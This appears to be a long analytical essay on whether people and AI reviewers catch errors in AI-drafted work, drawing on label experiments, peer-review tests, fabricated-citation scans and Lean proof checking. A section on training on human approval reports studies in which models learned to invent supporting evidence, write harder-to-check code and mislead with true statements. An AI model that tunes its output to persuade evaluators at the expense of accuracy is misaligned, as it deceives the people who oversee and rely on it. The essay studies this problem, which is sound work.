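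Models sometimes all fail on the same questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On one of them, all 37 gave the same wrong answer, so the answer key may be wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 newer models all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a standard mathematics test. That is more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models, although it amounts to only 17 problems.

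Human experts are not fully independent either, since they read the same textbooks and sometimes copy each other's citations. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tried to compare how independent people and models are. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes under a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39). When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models with the same accuracy.

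By the same method, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which suggests that people share fewer errors. But the comparison favours them. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so an error that most people made was not counted. The people were also ordinary annotators, and experts with the same training might share more errors.

A common remedy is to choose a checker from a different developer. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, which read the models' internal activity instead of their answers, this lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the models. That rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a firm would do better to look for an accurate checker than for one from a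 different developer.

They also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The user asks both models to judge a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. This test revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers. It misses the rest because the models make those errors consistently, for example by accepting that 61 is more than 72 and rejecting that it is less.

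A second model is more useful for finding errors than for confirming that there are none. If nine models vote, a mistake that most of them share wins, but if they search a document for errors, only one of them has to find each error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best one caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. However, the best reviewer also made 512 comments, all of which someone would have to read, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

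*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 AI-written samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the samples caught 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a strong model from another developer raised the share to 56.7%. But two reviews by the outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small, cheap outside model did no better than the original.

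Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Omissions were also the main weakness of the AI discharge summaries, so an AI reviewer is likely to help least with the most common errors in such drafts. A person with the source documents and a list of what the draft must include would be a better choice to check for omissions.

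### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers adjust the first model to score well with the second. Raters can't verify everything, so they reward answers that look right. Being right is often the easiest way to look right, but when it isn't, the training may teach a model to make its wrong answers more convincing. Reviewers would then catch fewer errors even if the model made no more of them.

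Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using small models that answered questions about long stories or wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. Training the models on human approval barely made them more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs. The question-answering models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, passed the evaluators' own tests and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

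In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published in ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious faults in the experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer in about 87% of cases. The second model, which scored the answers, never saw the stories. The three researchers repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer lost accuracy as it gained approval. They did not repeat the tests on human evaluators or retrain the programming model.

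Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because human raters often can't check everything either. Their critics are right that this is a poor model of ordinary training, where developers try to give raters what they need. But the defence is more plausible for expert work, since people who rate a 30-page legal memo are unlikely to read every case it cites. The two sets of results are compatible if training on approval teaches accuracy when raters can check the answers, and persuasion when they can't. In that case, the problem would be worst in work that is hard to review.

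*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect. Training a model on approval greatly increased the share of its answers that got the top rating, to more than 80%. But in one of the tests, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims, and did more "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. Paltering is especially hard for reviewers to catch because a misleading sentence can pass a fact check. Neither this experiment nor the one by Wen and colleagues measured how strong the tendency is in the leading models of late 2026.

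People also learn to please whoever checks their work. A junior lawyer who knows that a partner reads only the first few pages will take the most care with those. But a model can learn from far more judgements than a junior lawyer receives, so it may adapt more closely to what raters fail to check. Reviewers can respond by using checks that the raters didn't. In a pilot study for the programming experiment, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, so a reviewer who tries complicated inputs has a better chance of finding what those tests missed.

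### Differences between models

The discharge summary studies used models that are now old. OpenAI has since released several stronger ones, including GPT-5.5, which topped Litvak's ranking, so a hospital buying a tool now can probably expect fewer errors than the San Francisco physicians counted. It has less reason to be confident that omissions have fallen as fast as other errors, because GPT-5.5 and other systems missed all seven of Litvak's undetected omissions.

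Current AI systems also differ widely in cost and in how many errors they catch. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of Litvak's planted errors for about 30 cents a paper. Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 36 for less than half a cent, and Reviewer3, a commercial paper-reviewing tool, caught 30. Refine.ink, another specialist tool, caught 57 for about $50 a paper, though it found some errors that the other systems missed. An institution that used any of these could truthfully describe a paper as "checked by AI".

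The best model also depends on the task. When Chen compared 15 models in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best on a mixed set of test questions, with 92.3% correct. On a harder set, the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 85.0%. At least one of the 15 models correctly answered 96.7% of the mixed set, so another model was right on more than half of the questions that Opus got wrong. But Chen found no reliable way to predict which model that would be. Four automatic methods for choosing a model for each question did little or no better than always using the best single model, and some did worse.

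These differences support the objection that "AI" is too broad a category for a single rule. A rule for each model would fit better, but a tool's users don't always control which model is in it. At the Dutch hospital, the records software supplier chose the model and wrote its instructions, and the researchers could not change the model or publish the instructions. A hospital in that position has to judge the finished product, because results for the model alone may not apply to the product.

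## Do reviewers check AI drafts less carefully?

In a hospital, the number of AI errors that reach the next doctor depends on how many the tool makes and how many reviewers catch. Reviewers might check a draft less carefully when they know AI wrote it, or they might distrust it and check more carefully. Comparing how they review real AI and human drafts won't show which, because the drafts differ. Label experiments avoid this problem by having everyone judge the same work and changing only whether it is labeled as AI or human.

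### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the label experiment closest to this question. Each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers saw a student exercise with five answers and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI grading system had. The mark was always three points off. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right and the fair mark was 2. Each teacher then entered their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

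| Suggested mark | Average remaining error, colleague's mark | Average remaining error, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI left 22% more error in it. That figure adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as subject and county, while the raw averages in the table differ by only 14%. The adjusted difference is 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. If reviewers generally left 22% more error in AI work, an AI drafter would have to make about 18% fewer errors than a human for the finished work to be equally accurate.

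When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, so this result alone is weak evidence that the label doesn't matter. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed the lenient and harsh versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between the two.

The teachers' corrections were poor whichever label they saw. They left about half of the harsh error in place and about 60% of the lenient one. The suggested mark seems to have influenced them more than its source did. The experiment can't show by how much, because no group marked the same work without a suggestion.

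It is less clear why teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand. After marking the work, they rated the grader's ability, fairness, sense of responsibility and other qualities. Goulas and colleagues calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47% (the two overlap). They conclude that teachers deferred to an AI they thought competent. That is hard to reconcile with another of their findings, that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. The teachers may also have chosen ratings that justified the marks they had just given.

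The label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between groups could be due to chance, and years of teaching experience made no significant difference. Still, a school would probably choose someone from these groups to check its AI grading, such as a young, well-qualified teacher who likes technology.

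The experiment can't show whether people relax after months of correct marks from an AI, because each teacher marked only one exercise. The teachers also had a checklist showing which answers were right and wrong, so they only had to act on that evidence rather than find the error themselves. The experiment therefore measures automation bias and provides little evidence about complacency.

### Checking an AI's figures

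In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and the AI's figure for one year and one category of emissions, which the worker marked correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task. Each worker checked ten figures, and the results cover the last seven, of which four were wrong.

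Half of the workers had to type the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues accounted for the workers' characteristics. The typing requirement therefore changed which mistakes workers made without making them less accurate overall. That change would be harmful in a pharmacy, where missing a wrong dose is much worse than querying a right one.

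Much professional review has the same design, because approving a document takes only a signature, while objecting to it takes a written explanation. One remedy would be to require the same work either way, such as a page reference for every figure, accepted or rejected. Beck and colleagues instead suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

About 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who liked AI missed more errors and were less accurate than the sceptics, though the sceptics rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. However, the researchers only measured attitudes and didn't try to change them, so the result doesn't show that making someone more sceptical would make them a better reviewer.

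Offering a bonus for accuracy made no difference, but this was a weak test of incentives. The bonus was £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers, so the average worker could expect to gain about 7.5p. A lawyer who could lose their licence has a much stronger reason to be careful.

The kind of error affected the catch rate far more than anything the researchers changed about the task. Workers caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Physicians also caught only between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, in a test by Biro and colleagues (2025) described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They caught omissions about as often as false statements. Reviewers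 would have had to catch 37% of the errors in the San Francisco hospital's AI discharge summaries for these to match the doctors' own, so a review like this one might not have been enough.

Neither experiment shows whether reviewers check AI drafts less carefully than human ones. Beck and colleagues' workers saw every figure labeled as AI work, and nobody checked the same figures under a human label. The physicians' catch rate also covers only AI drafts. These results show that people check AI work badly, but they might check a colleague's work just as badly.

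### Experts who give AI too little weight

Reviewers can also distrust AI too much. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish family doctors to estimate the chance that hypothetical patients had a urinary tract infection. The doctors first gave an estimate based on the symptoms. Some then revised it using the result of a dipstick urine test, which they use routinely, and others using a prediction from an AI tool. The researchers told both groups that their result would detect 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of patients who had none.

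The doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after seeing the dipstick result and 10.9 after seeing the AI's prediction. About a third of those who saw the AI's predictions largely ignored them, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick results. Doctors at clinics that used more technology, such as video consultations, were more likely to take the AI's predictions into account.

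Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far the estimates should have moved. A positive result is twice as likely in a patient with an infection as in one without (80% against 40%), so it should double the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%), so it should cut the odds to a third. From a starting estimate of 50%, a positive result should raise the chance of infection to 67%, and a negative result, which is more informative, should lower it to 25%.

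The doctors allowed for this with the dipstick but not with the AI. They responded by about the right amount when the AI predicted an infection, but too little when it predicted none. As a result, they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI prediction than after a negative dipstick test, although the two results were equally good evidence.

In a later part of the experiment, doctors saw both results. Some also learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. They still revised their estimates almost as much as doctors who believed the two results were independent. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study made a similar mistake. A reviewer would do the same by treating an AI's own summary of a source as confirmation of what the AI's draft says about that source.

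This is good evidence that experts can underuse AI, but it compares AI with a familiar test, not a colleague. The doctors had years of experience with dipsticks and none with this tool, so they may have distrusted it because it was new. They might become less cautious with practice. They were also combining two judgements, which differs from checking a finished draft for errors, where some distrust is useful.

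In both the Greek and Danish experiments, people relied on the AI more when it reported a problem. The teachers gave extra weight to an AI mark that was too harsh but not to one that was too lenient, and the doctors believed the AI more readily when it reported an infection than when it ruled one out. Neither experiment was designed to compare warnings with reassurance, so this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, people are more likely to let an AI's unfair criticism stand than its unjustified approval, which would matter most to students, job applicants and authors whose work an AI assesses first.

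### How a label changes editing

Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts of published papers. Some abstracts were the originals and others were GPT-4o versions, and only some editors were told which kind they had. Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the original without knowing where the text had come from. Editors could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of the three accepted their version. The table gives the average number of characters the editors changed.

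| Abstract written by | Editors not told | Editors told |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 310 | 248 |
| AI | 245 | 211 |

Editors who didn't know the source changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable, and editors who found an abstract more readable changed it less. So reviewers may edit AI drafts more lightly because the drafts are easier to read. Hiding the source wouldn't prevent this, and an experiment that varies only the label can't detect it, because everyone in it reads the same text.

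Editors made a fifth fewer edits to human abstracts when they knew the source. Hazra and colleagues suggest that people feel reluctant to rewrite a text once they know a person wrote it. Edits to AI abstracts also fell, but that drop could be due to chance. There is no sign that the AI label made people edit more.

By contrast, when the abstracts had no labels, editors with doctorates changed the AI ones more than the human ones, perhaps because they noticed weaknesses that less experienced editors mistook for good writing. If so, an expert's check of an AI draft is worth more than an average reviewer's, even when both put in the same effort.

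The number of characters changed is a poor measure of care, since changing a single character can correct a wrong dose. Editors who knew that the abstracts were AI-generated changed less, yet reviewers accepted 77% of their abstracts, compared with 71% from editors who did not know. That difference could also be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that the lighter editing did harm.

Daems and Macken (2020) measured quality in a study that gave professional translators texts to correct and misled some of them about whether a person or a machine had produced the translation. Li and Daems (2025) report in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality* that the professionals changed machine translations most, and improved them most, when they believed a human had written them. This suggests that people correct machine work less thoroughly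 when they know a machine produced it. But translators treat revising a colleague's translation as a different job from correcting a machine's, and they make more stylistic changes when revising a colleague's, so part of the difference may reflect what they thought the job required.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), a small eye-tracking study, found that 32 programmers examined code labelled as written by a language model as thoroughly as unlabelled code, and spent longer on it. Programmers may be more wary than other reviewers because faulty code fails visibly and they have seen AI code fail before, while a wrong figure in a report can go unnoticed for years.

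These studies don't support a general rule that people check AI work less carefully. Their results are more consistent about who relies on AI most. The Greek teachers who were confident with technology deferred to it more, the online workers who liked AI missed more of its errors, and the editors who said they would use AI themselves made fewer changes when they knew a draft came from it. In Denmark, the same tendency helped because the AI's predictions were worth using. An organisation that lets its AI enthusiasts volunteer to review AI drafts will probably catch a smaller share of errors than one that includes some sceptics.

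### When errors become rare

A reviewer's catch rate may depend less on the label than on how often there are errors to catch. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, in which people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did (figures from *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). This rise in the share of targets missed when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

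Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the low-prevalence effect too. When targets are rare, people may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, or pay less attention to objects that look like one.

If reviewers of written work behave the same way, better models will lower their catch rate. Suppose that half of a firm's 1,000 drafts contain an error and reviewers miss 7% of the 500 errors, so 35 get through. The firm then switches to a model that makes an error in only 1% of drafts, and its reviewers now miss 30% of the ten errors, so three get through. Errors in the drafts fell fiftyfold, but errors in the finished work fell only about twelvefold. If a new model only halves the error rate and reviewers then miss twice as large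 a share, just as many errors get through as before.

Some loss of vigilance is reasonable, because the amount of checking worth doing falls as errors become rarer. A reviewer who cuts back for that reason can still decide to check more when the stakes are higher. People in visual search experiments seem to have less control over their vigilance, since they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if experimenters make them wait before answering.

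The effect doesn't depend on who produced the work. A reviewer who spends years reading an excellent lawyer's briefs would probably also begin to miss errors. But if AI drafts come to contain fewer errors than human ones, the same reviewers, following the same steps, would probably catch a smaller share of the errors in the AI drafts, even if they didn't know which drafts those were.

There is little evidence that people are more likely to miss targets in text when those targets are rare. *Hacking The Human* tested the effect on email, where the rare targets are attacks. It describes accuracy as falling by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in the frequency of attacks. But spotting a malicious email among harmless ones is closer to screening luggage than to reviewing a legal memo. A weapon has a fairly familiar shape, while an error in a memo can be a wrong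 date, a misread case or a missing argument. A lawyer can also look things up, and may find several errors in one document.

The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment checked less when Lijo told it the error rate was lower. But people in visual search experiments learn the rate from experience.

Beck and colleagues ran a small test of whether workers' early experience with the AI affected their checking. The AI's first three figures were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how well they checked the other seven. Three figures may be too few to make anyone complacent, and more than half of the remaining figures were wrong, so the workers soon had reasons to pay attention. Every mark that the Greek teachers saw was wrong too. If people are more likely to miss errors in text when errors are rare, experiments with so many errors will overestimate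 how well people catch the occasional error of a good model.

### Remedies for inattention

Planting errors is the best-tested way to counter the low-prevalence effect. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one image in ten contained a T. Adding 50 images, each followed by the right answer, to a block of 250 helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary images. Half of the added images contained a T in one version, and all of them did in the other. False alarms stayed rare. A later experiment suggested that the extra Ts helped by making Ts seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

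The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly Ts helped them find Ts much more than Os. This suggests that planting fabricated citations in text would train reviewers to find fabricated citations but do little for omissions, so a firm would have to plant the kinds of error its drafts contain. It might also have to plant many of them. In the first experiment, the researchers added one extra image for every five ordinary ones, and few firms would want to plant errors in that many drafts, especially since someone has to remove them all before the drafts go out.

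Other studies are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cancers into the images did not improve detection compared with having two people read them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also produced more false alarms. Becker and colleagues list several further attempts:

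| Remedy | Result in visual search |
|---|---|
| Making people wait before they answer | Did not remove the effect |
| Showing people which areas they had not yet looked at | Did not help |
| Showing half of the objects at a time | Did not reduce the effect |
| Filming people as they search | Better detection overall, but no reduction in the effect |
| Having two people search | Mixed results |

The first two results are a reason to be wary of minimum review times and of software that makes people scroll through every page before approving a document. These measures may stop the laziest reviewers from signing unread work, but they don't make anyone expect to find an error.

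Airports already plant targets routinely. Many countries require software that projects fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and a message immediately afterwards shows the screener that the weapon was fake. Airports use the software mainly to train screeners and identify those who need more training, but Becker and colleagues' results suggest that it may also help screeners find real weapons.

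Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations from the AI are often not enough to reduce automation bias in people who work with it. Very technical or very simple explanations can even increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI. Making people put more effort into verification reduced complacency. In the experiment where workers had to type corrections, the effort came only after a worker had decided that the AI was wrong, so the two findings don't conflict. Effort seems to help when people have to make it before deciding whether the AI is right.

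One way to require that effort would be to ask reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's answer. All of the doctors in the Danish experiment gave an estimate first, so it can't show whether this step helps. They still misjudged the AI's evidence, so the step doesn't guarantee sound judgment. Someone reviewing a long draft can't write the whole thing first, but can list what it should contain. Before opening the AI's plans, an engineer could list the safety features that local rules require, and would then have a better chance of noticing a missing one. Making such a list is a sensible precaution, but none of these experiments tested it.

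The advice to rotate reviewers is also untested. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends rotating the work among teams, appointing an "AI skeptic" each week and sometimes bringing in outside experts, who are less used to a system that is usually right. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are and comparing that with their results. The first three ideas are plausible, but a fresh reviewer knows less about a particular tool's typical faults. Appointing a sceptic may not help much, because the sceptical workers in the greenhouse gas experiment already distrusted AI, and an enthusiast given the role for a week may check no better than before.

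Coney also recommends planting errors and sharing the results anonymously among the team. Even if this didn't make reviewers more attentive, it would measure what share of the errors they catch. A firm could plant the same errors in some of its human drafts and some of its AI drafts and see which ones its reviewers find. Real drafts also differ in style and content, so the firm could then repeat the test without labels to see how much of any difference comes from knowing the source.

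## Where the same checks failed and where they worked

Medical journals planted errors in papers to test their reviewers long before anyone had to review an AI draft. The results show how much ordinary peer review catches in papers written by people, and any claim that review fails on AI drafts needs to be compared with that baseline.

### What peer reviewers catch in human papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn ran one of the best-known tests of peer review in 1998. They took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses each. According to *The Peer Review Process*, nobody spotted more than five.

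The three researchers also hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. Neither change significantly affected how many weaknesses reviewers found, although hiding the names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection. Signing a review is a much smaller commitment than sealing an engineering plan, but the result is still a reason not to expect people to find more errors because their name is on the document.

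In a later, larger test at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, Schroter, Black and colleagues (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008) sent three doctored papers to each of 607 reviewers. Every paper had nine major errors and five minor ones. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper helped only slightly. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

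These tests could understate what reviewers notice, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may not list the others. That can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

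Journals normally use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each independently found 30% of the major errors in a human-written paper, together they would find 66% (1 − 0.7³) and miss about a third. They probably find less than 66% in practice, because some errors are much easier to spot than others and several reviewers will report the same ones.

In the test by Biro and colleagues, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients also caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but these figures don't support the idea that review works well on human drafts and fails only on AI drafts.

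### Fabricated citations at NeurIPS and ICLR

Some of the reviewers most familiar with language models' errors work for machine-learning conferences, and they still missed fabricated citations. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 accepted papers and confirmed 100 fabricated citations in about 50 of them (they give both 51 and 53 as the number of papers). At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper.

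Fabricated citations often look right, but one of these listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several had identification numbers that ended in a row of Xs. One paper contained at least 13 of the 100. Anyone with some knowledge of the field who read its reference list would probably have become suspicious, so most likely no such person read it.

GPTZero sells the tool it used for the scan, which gives it a reason to make the problem look large. However, it published the citations, so readers can look them up. The company's interest matters more for how it counted. One of the 100 entries refers to a real paper but leaves out two of its authors and adds someone who wasn't one. People make this kind of mistake too, although an AI may well have made this one.

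In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026), the NeurIPS board said it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations that year. It added that incorrect references in 1.1% of papers did not necessarily invalidate their content, since an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. The board is right that a bad reference doesn't refute an experiment, but telling reviewers to look for fabricated citations was not enough, even though they were experts in the technology.

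The NeurIPS scan doesn't show how often reviewers catch fabricated citations, because it covered only accepted papers and nobody has counted the fabrications in rejected ones. GPTZero had also looked at papers still under review for ICLR 2026. BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations* reports that 50 of 300 submissions had at least one obvious fabrication, which most of the three to five reviewers on each paper had missed. But Esau, Shmatko and colleagues wrote in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that the reviewers had missed every one. Some of those papers had received scores of 8 out of 10, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

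One in six submissions is far more than one in a hundred accepted papers, perhaps partly because careless papers tend to be rejected for other reasons. But the figures come from different conferences, and a company looking for examples may not have chosen its papers at random.

GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told Goldman that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or relied heavily on AI. This is a rough estimate, because AI-text detectors make mistakes. If it is about right, a reference check applied only to AI-written papers would have missed about half of the affected papers. Their authors may have written the text themselves and used a chatbot only for the bibliography.

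### Checking every reference

The organisers of ICLR and of ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, responded by checking references themselves. ICLR had announced in November 2025 that it would treat fabricated references as a breach of its code of ethics. According to its retrospective on the 2026 meeting (ICLR, 2026), software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so senior reviewers, called area chairs, examined the flagged references and the programme chairs then checked all of them again. The conference rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had looked at it, and authors could appeal.

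ACL ran its check later, on papers it had already accepted for its 2026 meeting. Reviewers had found many nonexistent references, and the conference had rejected those submissions, but ACL still identified more than 100 accepted papers with such references. Software flagged them, senior organisers confirmed that the sources did not exist, and ACL withdrew the acceptances. It applied the rule "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so nobody had to find out who or what had written a reference.

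*HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of about 300 ACL conference papers with hallucinated citations, finds that the problem grew sharply in 2025 and suggests that reviewers with heavy workloads may not have had time to verify citations.

ACL's response is probably the clearest practical example of a single standard for all work. AI made the error common, and the organisers changed the procedure for everyone. They didn't need authors to admit using AI, and a person who had invented a source would have received the same penalty. The organisers could check every paper because software did the searching and people only had to confirm what it flagged.

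It is harder to say whether the penalty was right. Some authors lost an acceptance, possibly after booking travel, for an error that may not have affected their results. ACL could have made them correct the reference instead. That would have repaired the published record just as well, but it would have given authors little reason to check references before submitting. ACL's executive later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so the penalty for a sound paper is mostly delay.

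A search for nonexistent sources also misses an older problem, which is citations that misreport real sources. Baethge and Jergas found this error in about one in six citations in medical papers, and a paper full of such errors would have passed ACL's check.

### The Deloitte report

Consultants' reports usually reach their readers without peer review. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian arm gave the federal employment department a report on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients. The department paid about A$440,000 for the report and published it in July. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

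The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Rudge had found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. In the corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. The department said the recommendations had not changed. A month later, *The Independent*, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported that a health staffing plan cited nonexistent research. The Canadian province had paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million for the plan.

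In Australia, the firm could have found the errors before delivering the report, and the department could have found them before publishing it. Whatever checks they made, a reader found the fabrications because he happened to know the supposed author of a cited book. A search for the title would have shown that the book didn't exist, so the failure suggests that nobody had the job of looking up the sources, rather than that AI errors were too subtle for the usual review. Perhaps readers of a consultant's report assume that whoever cited a book has opened it.

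The unchanged recommendations are less reassuring than they sound. If removing a quotation from a judgment and several sources didn't change the report's conclusions, either the remaining evidence was sufficient or the removed citations never supported those conclusions. A client can't tell which without going through the argument again.

### AI-written papers that passed review

Ordinary review has also passed a paper that AI wrote almost entirely. In *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), Yamada and colleagues, including researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI, describe submitting three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. One paper averaged 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. When the researchers checked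 the papers themselves, they found mistakes, such as crediting a famous type of neural network to the wrong source.

Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than main conferences do. Later in 2025, a paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed review for the main ACL conference, which accepts about a fifth of submissions. The paper described a method for getting language models to break their safety rules. Intology said that people had made the figures and fixed the formatting.

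In these cases, reviewers found AI-written papers good enough, so review doesn't automatically keep AI work out. But the cases don't show how often such papers are wrong. Sakana AI's team chose which three papers to submit, and only one did well enough. Zochi's acceptance was a single success, which isn't enough to establish an error rate.

Acceptance is also weak evidence that a paper is correct, whoever wrote it. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research by groups of AI agents, describes a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code for 204 *Science* papers from their authors and could reproduce the results of only 26%. The rest weren't necessarily false, but nobody could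 easily check them. If a reviewer finds about three in ten major errors, a paper with serious faults can pass, whether an AI or a human wrote it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics now has a much stricter form of review. Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose, skip steps they consider obvious, and rely on expert readers to notice if one is wrong. Lean is a programming language in which an author writes a proof so completely that a computer can check every step.

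To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines a number n as even if there is some whole number k for which n = k + k. The proof then starts with two even numbers, a = r + r and b = s + s, and has to give a number that, added to itself, makes a + b. The author gives r + s. To show that (r + r) + (s + s) equals (r + s) + (r + s), the proof must cite the rules that allow terms in a sum to be regrouped and reordered. If the author had given r × s instead, no rule would justify the step and Lean would reject the proof.

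A small part of Lean called the kernel does this checking. Other software can use any method to find a proof, including guesswork or a language model, but the proof doesn't count until the kernel accepts it. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry" or add their own assumptions, but readers can check for this by asking for a list of every assumption the finished proof depends on. Programmers have also written separate kernels, so a bug in one is less likely to let a false proof through.

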